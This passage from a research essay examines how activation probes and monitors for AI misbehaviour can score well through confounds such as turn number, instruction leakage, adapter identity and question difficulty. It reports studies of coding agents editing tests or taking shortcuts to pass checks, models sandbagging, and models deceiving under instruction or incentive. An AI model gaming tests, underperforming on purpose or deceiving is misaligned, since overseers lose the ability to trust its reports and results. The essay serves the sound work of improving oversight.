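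Jiang and colleagues' probes use activations from the final turn, so this context could improve their scores even if they detect nothing the agent does in that turn. Ranking rollouts of the same problem by final turn number alone gives an AUC of 0.732 with read-only tests and 0.431 with editable ones. The turn number is predictive partly because a failed turn leads to another, up to a limit of three. In the read-only setting, most shortcuts pass the visible tests and most honest rollouts fail them, so the two groups tend to stop on different turns.

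Run length can be misleading in other studies of coding agents as well. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that all 19 agents it examined took more steps on harder tasks. The relationship between run length and failure reversed depending on whether the study compared one agent's runs across tasks or different agents' runs on the same task.

To control for the turn number, Jiang and colleagues also computed the AUC among rollouts that share both the problem and the final turn. MultiMax's AUC barely changed, from 0.987 to 0.984. In the editable setting, the prompted monitor's AUC fell from 0.672 to 0.565, so much of its already weak signal there was related to when the rollout ended. The drawback of these finer groups is that more of them contain only one kind of rollout and drop out of the calculation.

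Attempts grouped by turn can still have different contexts. One agent may reach its third turn after two honest failures and another after two failed attempts to edit the tests. If an agent that has edited the tests once tends to do so again, a probe can predict the label from the earlier turns. A stricter experiment would save the conversation just before the final turn and sample many continuations from it, so that a probe could not use the context to tell them apart.

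### What an early score can show

Jiang and colleagues also ran their probes on partial final turns. These are the within-problem AUCs for MultiMax:

| Share of final turn read | Average share of rollout completed | Editable tests | Read-only tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52% | 0.887 | 0.623 |
| 25% | 60% | 0.896 | 0.716 |
| 50% | 73% | 0.940 | 0.873 |
| 75% | 87% | 0.950 | 0.946 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.981 | 0.997 |

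The problem statement cannot explain the 0.887, because the score compares attempts at the same problem. This makes the result better supported than some claims of early detection. Bulut reconstructed an earlier probe that predicts from a model's first four tokens whether its mathematical reasoning will succeed. The probe scored 0.849 when attempts at all problems were pooled, but 0.496 within the 22 problems that had enough failures to test.

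But 10% of the way through the final turn, the agent has on average already written about half of what it will write in the whole rollout, and the probe's activations can contain information about all of that text. In the editable setting, an earlier attempt to change the tests might account for much of the 0.887. In the read-only setting, the probe's 0.623 is lower than the 0.732 from the turn number alone, so this result gives little reason to use activations at that point.

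The measurement also depends on knowing which turn is the last and how long it is, which a monitor watching a live agent would not know. Final-turn length also predicts the label. With editable tests, ranking rollouts by this length gives a within-problem AUC of 0.216, or 0.784 with the order reversed. Testing the probe after a fixed number of tokens in every turn would remove the need for either piece of information.

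Jiang and colleagues state that their test measures detection before the turn ends, not before the shortcut begins. An agent that starts its reply by deleting a test may have taken the shortcut within the first 10% of the reply, in which case a correct alarm at that point would not be a prediction. To measure the warning time, someone would have to mark the token at which each shortcut starts.

The missing baseline is a probe at the last token before the final turn begins. If it also scored about 0.88 with editable tests, the first 10% of the final turn would add almost no information beyond what was available from the earlier turns. Rollouts that end after one turn would be an even cleaner test, as long as only rollouts with identical prompts are compared. They have no earlier attempts, so the score before the first output token must be exactly 0.5, and any later rise must come from what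 the agent writes.

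## When the label is set by an instruction or by the choice of model

Misbehaviour is often too rare to collect in quantity, so many researchers produce it on purpose. They instruct a model to deceive, or fine-tune a copy of it to cheat, and use the responses as positive examples. The label then records which instruction or model was used, and it matches the behaviour only if the model did what the researchers intended.

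Instruction leakage is prompt leakage in which the prompt asks for the behaviour. If the instruction sets the label, each prompt produces the behaviour either always or never, so the ceiling for a prompt-only probe is 1, as it is with greedy decoding. A probe that uses only word counts can reach this ceiling by detecting the instruction.

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) uses both kinds of label on the same model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each system prompt describes a scenario and states a fact, which the user then asks about. In the instructed dataset, the system prompt also tells the model to be honest or to deceive, and this instruction is the label. In the spontaneous dataset, the scenario gives the model an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so, and a judge model (GPT-4.1 mini) labels each response.

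Probes on the response tokens scored 1.000 on the instructed data and 0.981 on the spontaneous data. The 0.981 is better evidence because the label is harder to predict from the prompt in the spontaneous data, where a probe at the last prompt token scored only 0.604. In the instructed data, searching the system prompts is enough to score 1.000.

### Filtering out the tokens that reveal the behaviour

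*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* examines probes for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test), sycophancy and bias. The transcripts contained text that revealed the behaviour, such as system prompts or the model's written reasoning. Filtering out this text lowered the probes' AUC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. Such filtering is already standard for monitors that see only a model's output.

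To filter tokens for an activation probe, researchers can run the whole transcript through the model and store one vector per token. They then discard the vectors for tokens that reveal the behaviour, such as those in an order to underperform or in a sentence where the model writes that it will. They train and score the probe on the remaining vectors.

This does not remove what the model has already copied to other positions. In each layer, an attention head adds to the vector of token t the sum

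Σ α_ts V h_s, over all positions s up to and including t

where h_s is the vector at position s, V is a learned matrix, and the weights α_ts add up to 1. If s is a word of the instruction and α_ts is above zero, the vector of a later response token receives some information about the instruction. Discarding h_s afterwards does not change that sum.

The researchers could instead delete the instruction and run the model over the same response again. The model could then no longer attend to the instruction, but the new activations would come from processing the response without the instruction that prompted it. They may lack whatever accompanied the original decision to misbehave.

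*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes a training method in which each factual statement appears as the model's response under both an honest and a dishonest system prompt, and the probe has to predict which prompt was used. The probe receives activations only from the response, excluding its last five tokens. Since the responses are identical in both classes, a text classifier given only the response would score 0.5. Anything the probe learns about the label must therefore have reached the response tokens from the system prompt through attention.

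In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) use the same property for a different purpose. They train language models to answer questions about activations, including questions about the system prompt, such as what tone it specifies for the assistant. For some of these questions, the activations come only from the user's message.

A large drop in the score after filtering shows that the probe relied on the removed positions, but a stable score does not show that it detects behaviour, because the remaining positions may still encode the instruction.

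*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* also reports tests on model organisms, which are models fine-tuned to have a particular fault, that misbehaved without mentioning it in their output. The AUC was 0.51 for sandbagging, down from 0.89 in the unfiltered evaluation, and 0.58 for bias, down from 0.74. The sandbagging probe was therefore at chance when the text didn't reveal the behaviour. Instruction leakage is a plausible reason, but fine-tuning also changes a model's activations, and a fine-tuned model may underperform through a different mechanism than a model instructed to do so.

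Other sandbagging probes have had mixed results. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), deception probes gave higher scores to a model called Cedar when it was sandbagging than when a password restored its full performance. They showed no such increase on another model, Oak. Even for Cedar, the probes tended to score tic-tac-toe games that it played correctly as more deceptive than games in which it blundered on purpose.

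### Agents with an instruction to hack

The probe in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* used data from *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 331 command-line tasks with automatic checks that agents can cheat. Bercovich and colleagues gave some agents an extra prompt passage telling them to look for ways to pass the check without solving the task as intended. All 3,632 hacks in the collection come from agents with this instruction, and the 2,352 honest baselines come from agents without it.

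Belenky and colleagues excluded the original hack transcripts because a detector could match the instruction in the first message. A classifier that counted words in only the first two actions had reached an AUC of about 0.97. They instead used a version in which Bercovich and colleagues had removed the instruction and used a language model to rewrite the agents' messages without explicit references to hacking. Some clues survived, such as an agent describing itself as an "authorized Red Team QA Agent". Belenky and colleagues therefore had another model search for such remarks and dropped 1,246 of the 3,632 rewritten transcripts.

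The dataset also includes honest examples from agents that had the instruction. The test set contains 223 hacks, 248 attempts by instructed agents that the dataset does not count as hacks, and 219 baselines. A classifier that used only whether an agent had the instruction would have an AUC of (219 + 248/2) / 467 = 0.73. Without the 248 examples, its AUC would be 1.

The probe's AUC was 0.947 on the full test set and 0.965 when the baselines were the only negatives. The full-set AUC is an average over the two kinds of negative, so the AUC for separating hacks from the other attempts by instructed agents must be about 0.93. This is good evidence that the probe did not depend mainly on the instruction.

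The GPT-5.4 judge that Belenky and colleagues used for comparison gave a median suspicion score of 0.94 to the instructed attempts that did not count as hacks, and 0.05 to the baselines. The judge may have been responding to traces of the instruction. But about half of these instructed attempts earned no reward, and some may have been failed hacks, which are labelled negative.

The rewriting could also leak the label. The dataset's description mentions rewritten messages only for the hacks, so a detector might learn the style of the model that rewrote them. Rewriting the honest transcripts with the same model before training would remove this difference.

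When Belenky and colleagues removed the written reasoning at test time and kept the tool calls and terminal output, the detector's AUC fell from 0.947 to 0.621. The detector may have relied on stated intentions, the style of the rewritten text or remaining references to the instruction. They caution that they had trained the encoder on transcripts with reasoning, so the fall shows only that this encoder had learned to rely on it, not that the actions contain little evidence of hacking.

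They then trained a new encoder without the reasoning. It reached 0.763, but caught 23% of hacks at a 5% false alarm rate, compared with 83% for the original. In a comparison within tasks, its AUC was 0.72, the same as the pooled figure in that analysis, so the encoder was not relying on which tasks agents tend to hack.

The new encoder may still have relied on the instruction's effect on the agents. An instructed agent might search for the checking script even if it later solves the task honestly, and knowing only which agents had the instruction would give a score of about 0.73. The training objective could encourage this reliance, because one of the encoder's three targets is whether the agent was told to hack. Scoring the encoder only on instructed agents would show how well it detects hacking from actions alone.

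### Labels that record which model wrote the response

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, produced hacking through fine-tuning instead of an instruction. They trained two adapters (small sets of extra weights) for each of three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained the control adapter on ordinary instruction-following data and the hack adapter on *School of Reward Hacks*, a dataset of responses that game their evaluation. They then converted the activations into sparse features, of which only a few are active at a time, and trained a logistic regression to predict which adapter had produced them.

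Jiang and colleagues point out that these training labels identify the model variant. If the hack adapter gives an honest answer, its activations still count as positive examples.

At test time, both adapters received identical prompts. Each prompt appears equally often with each variant label, so any classifier given only the prompt text scores exactly 0.5. Comparing responses to the same prompt does not remove the confound, because the two responses still come from different models.

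A probe on the variants' own activations at the last prompt token could nevertheless score close to 1, because those activations depend on the model's weights as well as the prompt, and the weights differ. Neither variant has generated any text yet, so a high score would show that the probe can distinguish the variants without detecting any behaviour. This makes the prompt-position probe a much more useful check than a text baseline for studies that compare models.

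*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) suggests that such recognition would be easy. The study compared the activations of fine-tuned models with those of the original models on the first five tokens of 10,000 samples of unrelated text. Across 33 model organisms built from seven models, the average differences often revealed what the fine-tuning was about. An AI agent with access to the differences identified the broad objective of the fine-tuning more than twice as often as agents that could only chat with the models.

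Wilhelm and colleagues checked their monitor against behaviour by having GPT-4o judge the final answers. They report F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged responses that are hacks) and recall (the share of hacks that the monitor flags). On the hack adapters, F1 was 0.903 for Falcon, 0.961 for Llama and 0.784 for Qwen.

A monitor that recognised only the variant could get the same scores. It would flag every response from the hack adapter, so its recall would be 1 and its precision would be q, the share of those responses that GPT-4o judged to be hacks. With hacks as the positive class, its F1 would be 2q/(1 + q), which would match the three reported scores if q were 82%, 92% and 64%.

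The monitor also gave higher hack probabilities, on average, to adapters trained on a larger share of hacking examples, which ranged from 5% to 90%. The monitor was not trained on these adapters, so the result shows that it generalises to new variants. But it might be detecting how strong a trace the fine-tuning left, rather than hacking itself. For Llama, the hack probability was highest early in the reasoning and then declined, which also fits either explanation.

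The mixed adapters could settle the question, because an adapter that sometimes hacks and sometimes answers honestly produces both classes with the same weights. If a monitor detected only the adapter, its within-prompt AUC on that adapter's responses, with GPT-4o's judgments as labels, would be 0.5.

### Separating the condition from the behaviour

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) calls it perfect aliasing when two labels agree on every training example. The training data is then identical under either label, so training produces the same probe, and nothing in the data determines which label the probe's score measures.

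Jayabahu demonstrates this with a game in which a model knows a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally but report the opposite to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the answer the game requires are always equal. For a version of Gemma-2-9B that always deceived rivals, a probe trained to find the true bit on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000, so the true bit was still available in the activations despite the first probe's low score. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so separating the true bit from the required answer may not explain the whole gain.

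For reward hacking, the data need cases where the instruction and the behaviour differ. One option is to give every agent the same instruction and compare those that hack with those that don't. How well this works depends on the model. In the *Terminal Wrench* data, Claude Opus 4.6 produced 1,119 hacks and 1,027 honest solutions under the instruction to hack, but Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 1,495 hacks and only 38 honest solutions. Similarly, a lie detector described in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) is trained on truthful and dishonest responses to the same system and user messages, so the prompt text contains no information about the label.

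When all the responses share an instruction, the labels have to come from what the model did, which introduces judging errors. Luikham labelled 120 responses by hand, and the judge model agreed with 85% of the labels for fabrication and 82% of those for omission (withholding relevant facts). Labels taken from instructions also contain errors, because models do not always comply.

Testing a probe on uninstructed cases shows whether it has learned something that applies without the instruction. In Luikham's study, the best probe trained on instructed deception had an AUROC of 0.918 on spontaneous deception, so much of what it had learned carried over. A classifier trained on instructed data that also had to name the type of deception got every instructed example right, but it correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions.

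The probe should stay fixed during such a test. Across 14 variants of a system prompt, Jayabahu found AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 when the probe was retrained for each variant, but from 0.875 to 1.000 with a single fixed probe. Most of the apparent difference between prompts therefore came from retraining.

To make such tests easier, *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combines data from eleven public sources and records whether each behaviour arose without an explicit instruction to hack or was elicited on purpose. Researchers can use this information to report separate scores for the two groups, but they still need to compare similar tasks, since the sources also differ in task type, length and labelling method.

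The main drawback of uninstructed cases is that they can be rare. Luikham's test of whether an intervention stopped spontaneous fabrication appears to have used only 29 scenarios, judging by the reported percentages, and the study dropped a third type of deception, distortion, because spontaneous examples were too hard to produce. Under *HACKTRACE*'s neutral read-only prompt, where 0.9% of attempts took a shortcut, collecting 150 shortcuts would take about 16,000 attempts, compared with roughly 700 under the prompt that permits them.

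A team can get by with fewer uninstructed examples by training on instructed ones and saving the uninstructed ones for testing. This can work well. Jayabahu cites earlier work in which probes trained on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on new cases of strategic deception. If there are enough uninstructed examples for both training and testing, training on them may work better. Luikham's probe trained on spontaneous deception scored 0.999 on instructed deception, a much smaller drop than when training on instructed deception and testing on spontaneous deception, although this result comes from one model and one set of generated scenarios.

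## Predicting wrong answers from the question alone

Some questions are harder than others, so a classifier that sees only the question can often predict which ones a language model will get wrong, even when nobody has written the label into the prompt. Many researchers have trained probes to predict from activations whether an answer will be correct, and two studies measured how much of such a probe's score the question alone can explain. The amount varied a lot with the dataset, the model and the label. It also depends on how one compares the probe's score with the question-only classifier's, because subtracting one from the other can mislead.

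### A small encoder that predicts a larger model's mistakes

Seo and colleagues call their measure the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE). They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer a set of factual questions and labelled each answer right or wrong. They then gave the same questions to sBERT, a sentence encoder with about 350 times fewer parameters, and trained a small neural network to predict Llama's labels from sBERT's vectors. The score of this network is the AQE. They trained a second network of the same design on Llama's own hidden states, taken before it answers, and subtracted:

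model-side effect ≈ AUC(Llama's hidden state) − AUC(sBERT's vector)

They attribute the difference to information about the model, such as whether it has learned the fact in question.

The encoder is deliberately small, so that it captures simple properties of a question, such as its topic, but stores few facts. Seo and colleagues therefore assume that the facts sBERT does store are unrelated to those Llama stores, and that its vectors can predict Llama's mistakes only through properties of the question.

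Their clearest results come from ParaRel, a set of 25,133 questions about 31 kinds of fact, or domains, such as a person's field of work. In the original version, the training and test questions come from the same 15 domains, and in a stricter version the test questions come from the other 16.

| Predictor of Llama-3-8B's mistakes on ParaRel | Same domains | New domains |
|---|---|---|
| sBERT's vector (the AQE) | 0.826 | 0.576 |
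| Llama's hidden state | 0.888 | 0.703 |
| Difference | 0.062 | 0.128 |
| Llama's confidence in a one-word answer | 0.692 | 0.731 |

An encoder with no access to Llama can predict from the question alone whether Llama will answer correctly. Its AUC is 0.826, compared with 0.888 for Llama's hidden states. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, the AUCs are 0.860 for the encoder and 0.899 for the hidden state. A high AUC from hidden states is therefore not, by itself, good evidence that they encode whether Llama can answer a question.

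Much of the encoder's success comes from what Seo and colleagues call the domain shortcut. Llama's success rate in a ParaRel domain tends to be near 0 or 1, so recognising the domain is often enough to guess the label. Part of this shortcut comes from faulty labels. In ParaRel, the only accepted answer for Daniel Bernoulli's field of work is "physics", although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. A model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong, and a classifier can learn that answers about fields of work are usually wrong. Learning this pattern improves the classifier's score on ParaRel, but the pattern would no longer hold if someone corrected the answer key.

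A classifier can also use the form of a question as a shortcut. A model that guesses will get half of yes/no questions right but almost no open questions. On Mintaka, another set of factual questions, Llama-3-8B answered 73% of yes/no questions correctly and 40% of numerical ones. In an equal mixture of the two, a classifier that recognised only the question type would have an AUC of 0.67, by the ceiling formula derived earlier. Questions such as "How old is Barack Obama?" offer a similar shortcut, because the right answer changes over time and models tend to get it wrong.

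Testing on new domains removes much of the domain shortcut. The encoder falls to 0.576. The probe on Llama's hidden states also falls, by about 0.18, so it probably relied on the domain too. However, the two columns use different test questions, and the new domains may be harder to predict for other reasons.

A much simpler predictor scored higher than the probe on the new domains (0.731 compared with 0.703), and combining the two gave 0.761. Seo and colleagues told Llama to answer in one word and took the average probability of its most likely first tokens. They argue that a single number can hold little information about the topic, so this score must mostly reflect the model's confidence. The score could still carry some information about the topic, since a model can be systematically more confident in some domains than in others, but a classifier trained on a single number can hardly learn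 a separate success rate for each domain.

Seo and colleagues also conclude that probes use more information about the model once the shortcuts are weaker, because the difference rises from 0.062 to 0.128. But on Explain, where the model has to describe a named person, place or work at length, the difference falls from 0.153 to 0.067 when the test domains are new. The subtraction itself also has a problem, which affects the ParaRel result.

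### ConfabQA and its prompt baselines

Kazei compared probes against a baseline that used features of the question text instead of an encoder. His benchmark, ConfabQA, has 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. When a small model doesn't know an answer, it can refuse or confabulate, which means confidently giving a wrong answer. The benchmark tests whether the hidden state at the last prompt token can be used to predict if the model will answer correctly, refuse or confabulate. Decoding is greedy, so each question has one fixed label for a given model.

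Of the questions, 143 are about well-known facts, 153 are about obscure ones, and 488 are about events after the model's training data ends. The obscure questions prevent one kind of prompt leakage. If a benchmark contains only easy old questions and recent ones, "correct" and "old" are nearly the same label, and a probe can score well by detecting the year. The obscure questions are also old, but the model gets most of them wrong. For example, when asked who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony (Rod Steiger), Qwen3-1.7B confidently names another actor.

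At each of 29 layers, Kazei reduced the hidden state to 16 dimensions and trained a logistic regression on them, with five-fold cross-validation. He fitted his four baselines on the same folds. Besides TF-IDF, they are a set of eight simple features, including length, the year mentioned and the number of capitalised words, the same features plus the domain, and those plus the category, which stands for expected difficulty. The margin is the accuracy of the probe at its best layer minus the accuracy of the strongest baseline. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B:

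| What the classifier predicts | Questions | Always guessing the commonest label | Strongest prompt baseline | Probe | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or not, all questions | 784 | 70.0% | 80.0% | 82.4% | +2.4 |
| Correct or not, well-known and obscure | 296 | 52.7% | 81.8% | 84.8% | +3.0 |
| Correct or not, obscure only | 153 | 66.7% | 83.0% | 80.5% | −2.5 |
| Refusal or wrong answer, all questions | 549 | 73.2% | 82.0% | 89.4% | +7.4 |
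| Refusal or wrong answer, recent events only | 393 | 62.6% | 77.4% | 87.0% | +9.6 |

The probe's advantage in the second row depends heavily on the baseline. It is 32 points over always predicting the most common label, but only 3 points over predicting from the question text, which is less than the variation between folds. A paper that reported only the first comparison could claim that the model represents which questions it can answer correctly.

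When Kazei repeated the analysis on 30 random subsamples with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, the margin on all questions averaged 4.3 points and never fell below 1.7, so the activations probably add a little. On the well-known and obscure questions alone, the margin averaged 1.3 points and was sometimes negative, so there is no good evidence that the activations contribute once questions about recent events are removed.

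The margin for refusals is about four times the variation between folds. All 147 refusals concern recent events, so a classifier could use the year to tell many wrong answers from refusals. Restricting the data to recent events removes that clue, but the margin rises to 9.6 points, so the year does not account for it.

Nearly every refusal begins with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", and when Kazei translated the probe's direction into the model's vocabulary, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all forms of "as". So the probe mainly detects that the model is about to write this word. Adding the direction to the hidden state, at about 0.9 times the state's size, made 97% of formerly wrong answers open with refusal wording, but only 30% became refusals. Forcing the word "As" without changing the hidden state turned 37% into refusals. The direction thus affects the opening,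 but whether the answer becomes a refusal depends on how the model continues.

The size of the margin also depends on which model labels the answers. Qwen3-1.7B graded its own answers, and a Gemini model with web search then regraded them all and agreed on 87%. With Gemini's labels, the margin over TF-IDF fell from 7.7 to 3.9 points for refusals and rose from 6.0 to 9.8 points for correctness. This check did not include the other three baselines, and the one with the difficulty category would probably reduce the correctness margin. Still, the finding that activations add more for refusals than for correctness is less certain than the main table suggests.

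An automated audit of the benchmark's 400 recent-event questions without verified answers flagged 22 with a wrong answer or a false premise. It also flagged 63 groups of near-duplicates, which the folds do not keep together, and many questions come from templates such as "Who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in {year}?". Kazei expects the resulting similarity between folds to help the baselines at least as much as the probe, but he has not yet tested this.

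### The margin depends on the model and the dataset

Kazei ran the same analysis on two other small models. The refusal margin was 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B and 2.2 for Llama 3.2 3B. Llama refuses 97.5% of the recent-event questions that it fails to answer correctly, so the year alone almost determines the label. The strongest baseline is already 93.6% accurate, which leaves a probe little room to improve. On two other datasets, PopQA (questions generated from a database of facts) and TriviaQA (trivia questions), a probe for Llama's refusals beat the strongest baseline by 18.4 and 25.4 points, which suggests that Llama's activations do contain information about whether it will refuse.

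Llama's correctness probe varies in the same way. Over balanced subsamples, the average margins were:

| Model | ConfabQA | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +4.3 | +4.4 | +9.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +0.9 | +24.9 | +21.3 |

On ConfabQA, Llama got only one of the 488 recent-event questions right, so a classifier can predict most of its failures from the date. The other two datasets have no such clue, and on them Llama's activations are far more informative than Qwen's. Size does not explain the difference, because Qwen3-4B is larger than Llama 3.2 3B but had a margin of only 5.8 points on PopQA. Refusals do not explain most of the difference either. When Kazei excluded them and compared only correct with wrong answers, Llama's margins were still 20.8 and 17.7 points. Kazei suggests that the cause is Llama's training, which included a stage that taught the model to refuse questions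 it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly. Qwen's documentation describes nothing similar.

With the same code, correctness probes could appear to add almost nothing to the question text for Qwen on ConfabQA but a lot for Llama on PopQA. The prompt-only score also varies between datasets. In *HARISSA* (2026), a text classifier that saw only the question predicted a model's success with an AUROC of 0.74 on BBH, a mixture of reasoning tasks, but only 0.53 on MedQA, a set of medical questions. A baseline measured on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to how predictable the labels are on another.

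### Problems with subtracting the scores

Both studies subtract the baseline's score from the probe's score. A difference in AUC is hard to interpret because contributions from separate sources are not additive. In the earlier 80/20 example, evidence with an AUC of 0.70 raised the pooled AUC only from 0.80 to 0.86, so subtraction would put its contribution at 0.06.

We can estimate how large this effect is on ParaRel. Suppose the evidence about the question and the evidence about the model are independent and normally distributed with equal spread among right and wrong answers, and that the probe combines them as well as possible. Let z = Φ⁻¹(AUC), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Then

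z²(both) = z²(question) + z²(model)

When training and test use the same domains, z is 1.21 for Llama's hidden state and 0.94 for the encoder. This gives z = 0.77 for the evidence about the model, or an AUC of 0.78. With new domains, the z values are 0.53 and 0.19, and the evidence about the model has an AUC of 0.69. The model's contribution therefore shrinks on new domains by this calculation, although it doubles when measured by subtraction.

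The assumptions are crude, especially for ParaRel, where success rates cluster near 0 and 1. I would not rely much on 0.78 or 0.69 as estimates.

 But the example does show that a rise from 0.062 to 0.128 is no proof that the probe uses more information about the model.

In medical statistics, adding a new marker to an established model of disease risk may barely raise the AUC even if the marker is a real predictor, especially if the model's AUC is already high (Enserro and Miller, 2025, *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis*).

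Accuracy has a similar limit, since Llama's refusal baseline on ConfabQA is 93.6% accurate and no probe could beat it by more than 6.4 points. The probe makes 34% fewer errors than the baseline for Llama, 41% fewer for Qwen and 50% fewer for Gemma. These reductions are much closer together than the probe's accuracy margins over the baseline, which are 2.2, 7.4 and 16.3 points, although Llama's reduction is based on only about a dozen questions.

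Subtraction also credits the model with anything the baseline fails to extract from the question. For example, language models answer questions about famous people correctly more often, but an encoder as small as sBERT may not encode which people are famous. Llama's hidden states may encode fame, which would then be counted as self-knowledge, although any well-read person could judge it from the question. The same objection applies to Llama's large margin on PopQA. Kazei sampled those questions across five levels of popularity, but none of his four baselines includes popularity, and he expects that a better text classifier could outperform them.

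A stronger encoder can shrink the difference considerably. When Ashuach and colleagues used an embedding model with 8 billion parameters, the studied model's own hidden states had only a small advantage over it on factual questions and none in mathematics.

Kazei also measured how much choosing the best layer favours the probe. With shuffled labels, the probe's best layer still beat TF-IDF by 0.6 points on average, and by 1.3 points or more in one run in twenty. Llama's correctness margin of 0.9 points on ConfabQA is therefore not good evidence that the probe beats TF-IDF, but its refusal margin of 7.4 points is far too large for this bias to explain. Seo and colleagues avoided the bias by choosing the layer on validation data and scoring the probe on separate test questions.

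### Conditional probing

The combined classifier recommended at the start, which receives both the baseline features and the activations, has a formal version. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, write B for the baseline features, h for the activations and Perf for a classifier's performance. Ordinary subtraction computes

Perf(h) − Perf(B)

while conditional probing computes

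Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0])

where [B; h] is the two vectors joined end to end. The zeros only keep the inputs the same length, and training a classifier on B alone works too. Because both classifiers have the baseline features, the activations gain nothing by repeating them and lose nothing by lacking them.

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct. The topic determines the outcome on 80 of 100 questions but is uninformative about the other 20, and the activations reveal the outcome on only those 20. A classifier given only the topic predicts 80 outcomes correctly and guesses half of the rest, for an accuracy of 90%. A probe given only the activations predicts 20 correctly and guesses half of the other 80, for 60%. Subtracting the classifier's accuracy from the probe's gives −30 points. But a classifier given both inputs can predict every outcome, so conditional probing gives +10 points.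 Kazei's −2.5 on obscure questions therefore does not show that the hidden state adds nothing to the question text.

Medical researchers use the same design. *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* explains that assessing a new marker's value requires comparing a model that uses the established markers with one that also uses the new marker. The new marker's accuracy alone does not measure how much it adds to the established ones.

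Hewitt and colleagues measure performance by cross-entropy, which gives the result a precise meaning. Let V be a family of classifiers, such as all linear ones. Let H_V(Y | B) be the lowest average cross-entropy that any member of V can reach when it predicts the label Y from B. Conditional probing then estimates

I_V(h → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, h)

This is the usable information about the label that the activations add to the baseline. In theory it can't be negative, because a classifier can always give the activations zero weight, but it can be negative on a finite test set if the classifier has overfitted the activations.

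The restriction to a family of classifiers is essential for probes at the last prompt token, because an unlimited classifier with the prompt and the model's weights could compute the activation vector itself. Under ordinary information theory, the vector would then add no information. A positive result at this position therefore means that the activations make information already in the prompt easier for a simple classifier to use than the chosen baseline features do. Activations from the response can contain information that no function of the prompt contains, because the response can be sampled randomly.

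Hewitt and colleagues tried conditional probing on ELMo, which has two layers above its word vectors. Subtraction showed that the first layer contained 0.20 bits more than the word vectors about a word's part of speech, and the second layer 0.16 bits more. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. The drop from the first layer to the second was therefore 0.04 bits by subtraction but only 0.02 by conditional probing, so about half of the apparent loss was information that the word vectors already supplied.

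*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* shows how much the results of the two methods can differ. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, features of the written solution, such as its length and the model's confidence in each token, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.731. Hidden states scored 0.745, and both together scored 0.797. Subtracting the text score from the hidden-state score gives a difference of 0.014. Conditional probing, which measures how much hidden states add to the text features, gives 0.066, with a 95% interval from 0.021 to 0.112. The example mainly illustrates the arithmetic, because the probe's input text sometimes ended where the correct number first appeared, which leaked part of the label.

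A later test in the same paper comes closer to what a prompt-only check needs. On logic puzzles, a baseline that combined token confidence, features of the question and the model's hidden state at the last prompt token scored 0.709. Adding hidden states from the first 48 tokens of reasoning raised this to 0.758. The added states are averages that also cover the prompt, so some of the gain could still come from information about the puzzle. But when the probe compared a correct and an incorrect answer to the same puzzle, it ranked the correct one higher in 74% of 73 pairs, which recognising the puzzle cannot explain. A TF-IDF classifier on the same text reached 75%, so the model's words predicted correctness about as well as its activations did.

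### Fitting the combined classifier

Joining simple features to activations can fail without any obvious sign. Earlier versions of that paper joined a handful of simple features to 24,576 activation values, then compressed everything with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation. In one dataset, the simple features ended up with 0.011% of the weight, so the combined classifier was effectively a probe on hidden states alone. On one set of puzzles, the combined classifier and the hidden-state probe both scored exactly 0.763. The fix was to compress only the activations and add the simple features afterwards.

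Another option is to train the baseline first and pass its log-odds to the second classifier as a single input. The log-odds for each training question should come from a baseline that was not trained on that question. Otherwise the baseline will look much more accurate on the training questions than it is on new ones, and the second classifier will learn to ignore the activations.

The gain also needs a suitable confidence interval. In simulations, Enserro and Miller found that intervals based on the normal distribution are reliable only when the added predictor is strong. They recommend a bootstrap interval that covers the middle 95% of the resampled gains. For probes, each resample should draw whole questions, as in the bootstrap over problems described earlier.

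Researchers can also remove a prompt feature from the activations before training the probe. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) does this for prompt length. A probe at the last prompt token predicted whether a model's first attempt at a program would pass its tests with an AUC of 0.881, and prompt length alone gave 0.657. For each number h_j in the hidden state, the adjustment fits a straight line to prompt length ℓ and keeps only what the line does not explain:

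h̃_j = h_j − (a_j + b_j ℓ)

A linear probe on the adjusted activations h̃ can no longer use the part of the hidden state that varies linearly with length. Its AUC can be compared directly with 0.5, without subtracting another AUC. But the adjustment removes only the linear effects of measured features. A probe on h̃ could still predict failure from the fact that a task involves graph algorithms.

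## Evaluation awareness and unsafe requests: labels that describe the prompt

Some labels describe the prompt rather than the response. Researchers may want to know whether a model can tell a test from ordinary use, or whether a user is asking for something dangerous. Every copy of a prompt has the same label, so a prompt-only probe can in principle score 1. These labels don't describe behaviour, so a text baseline of 0.99 can't show that an activation probe has missed it. The baseline can still weaken researchers' conclusions about the model from the activation probe's score.

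### A direction made from two averages

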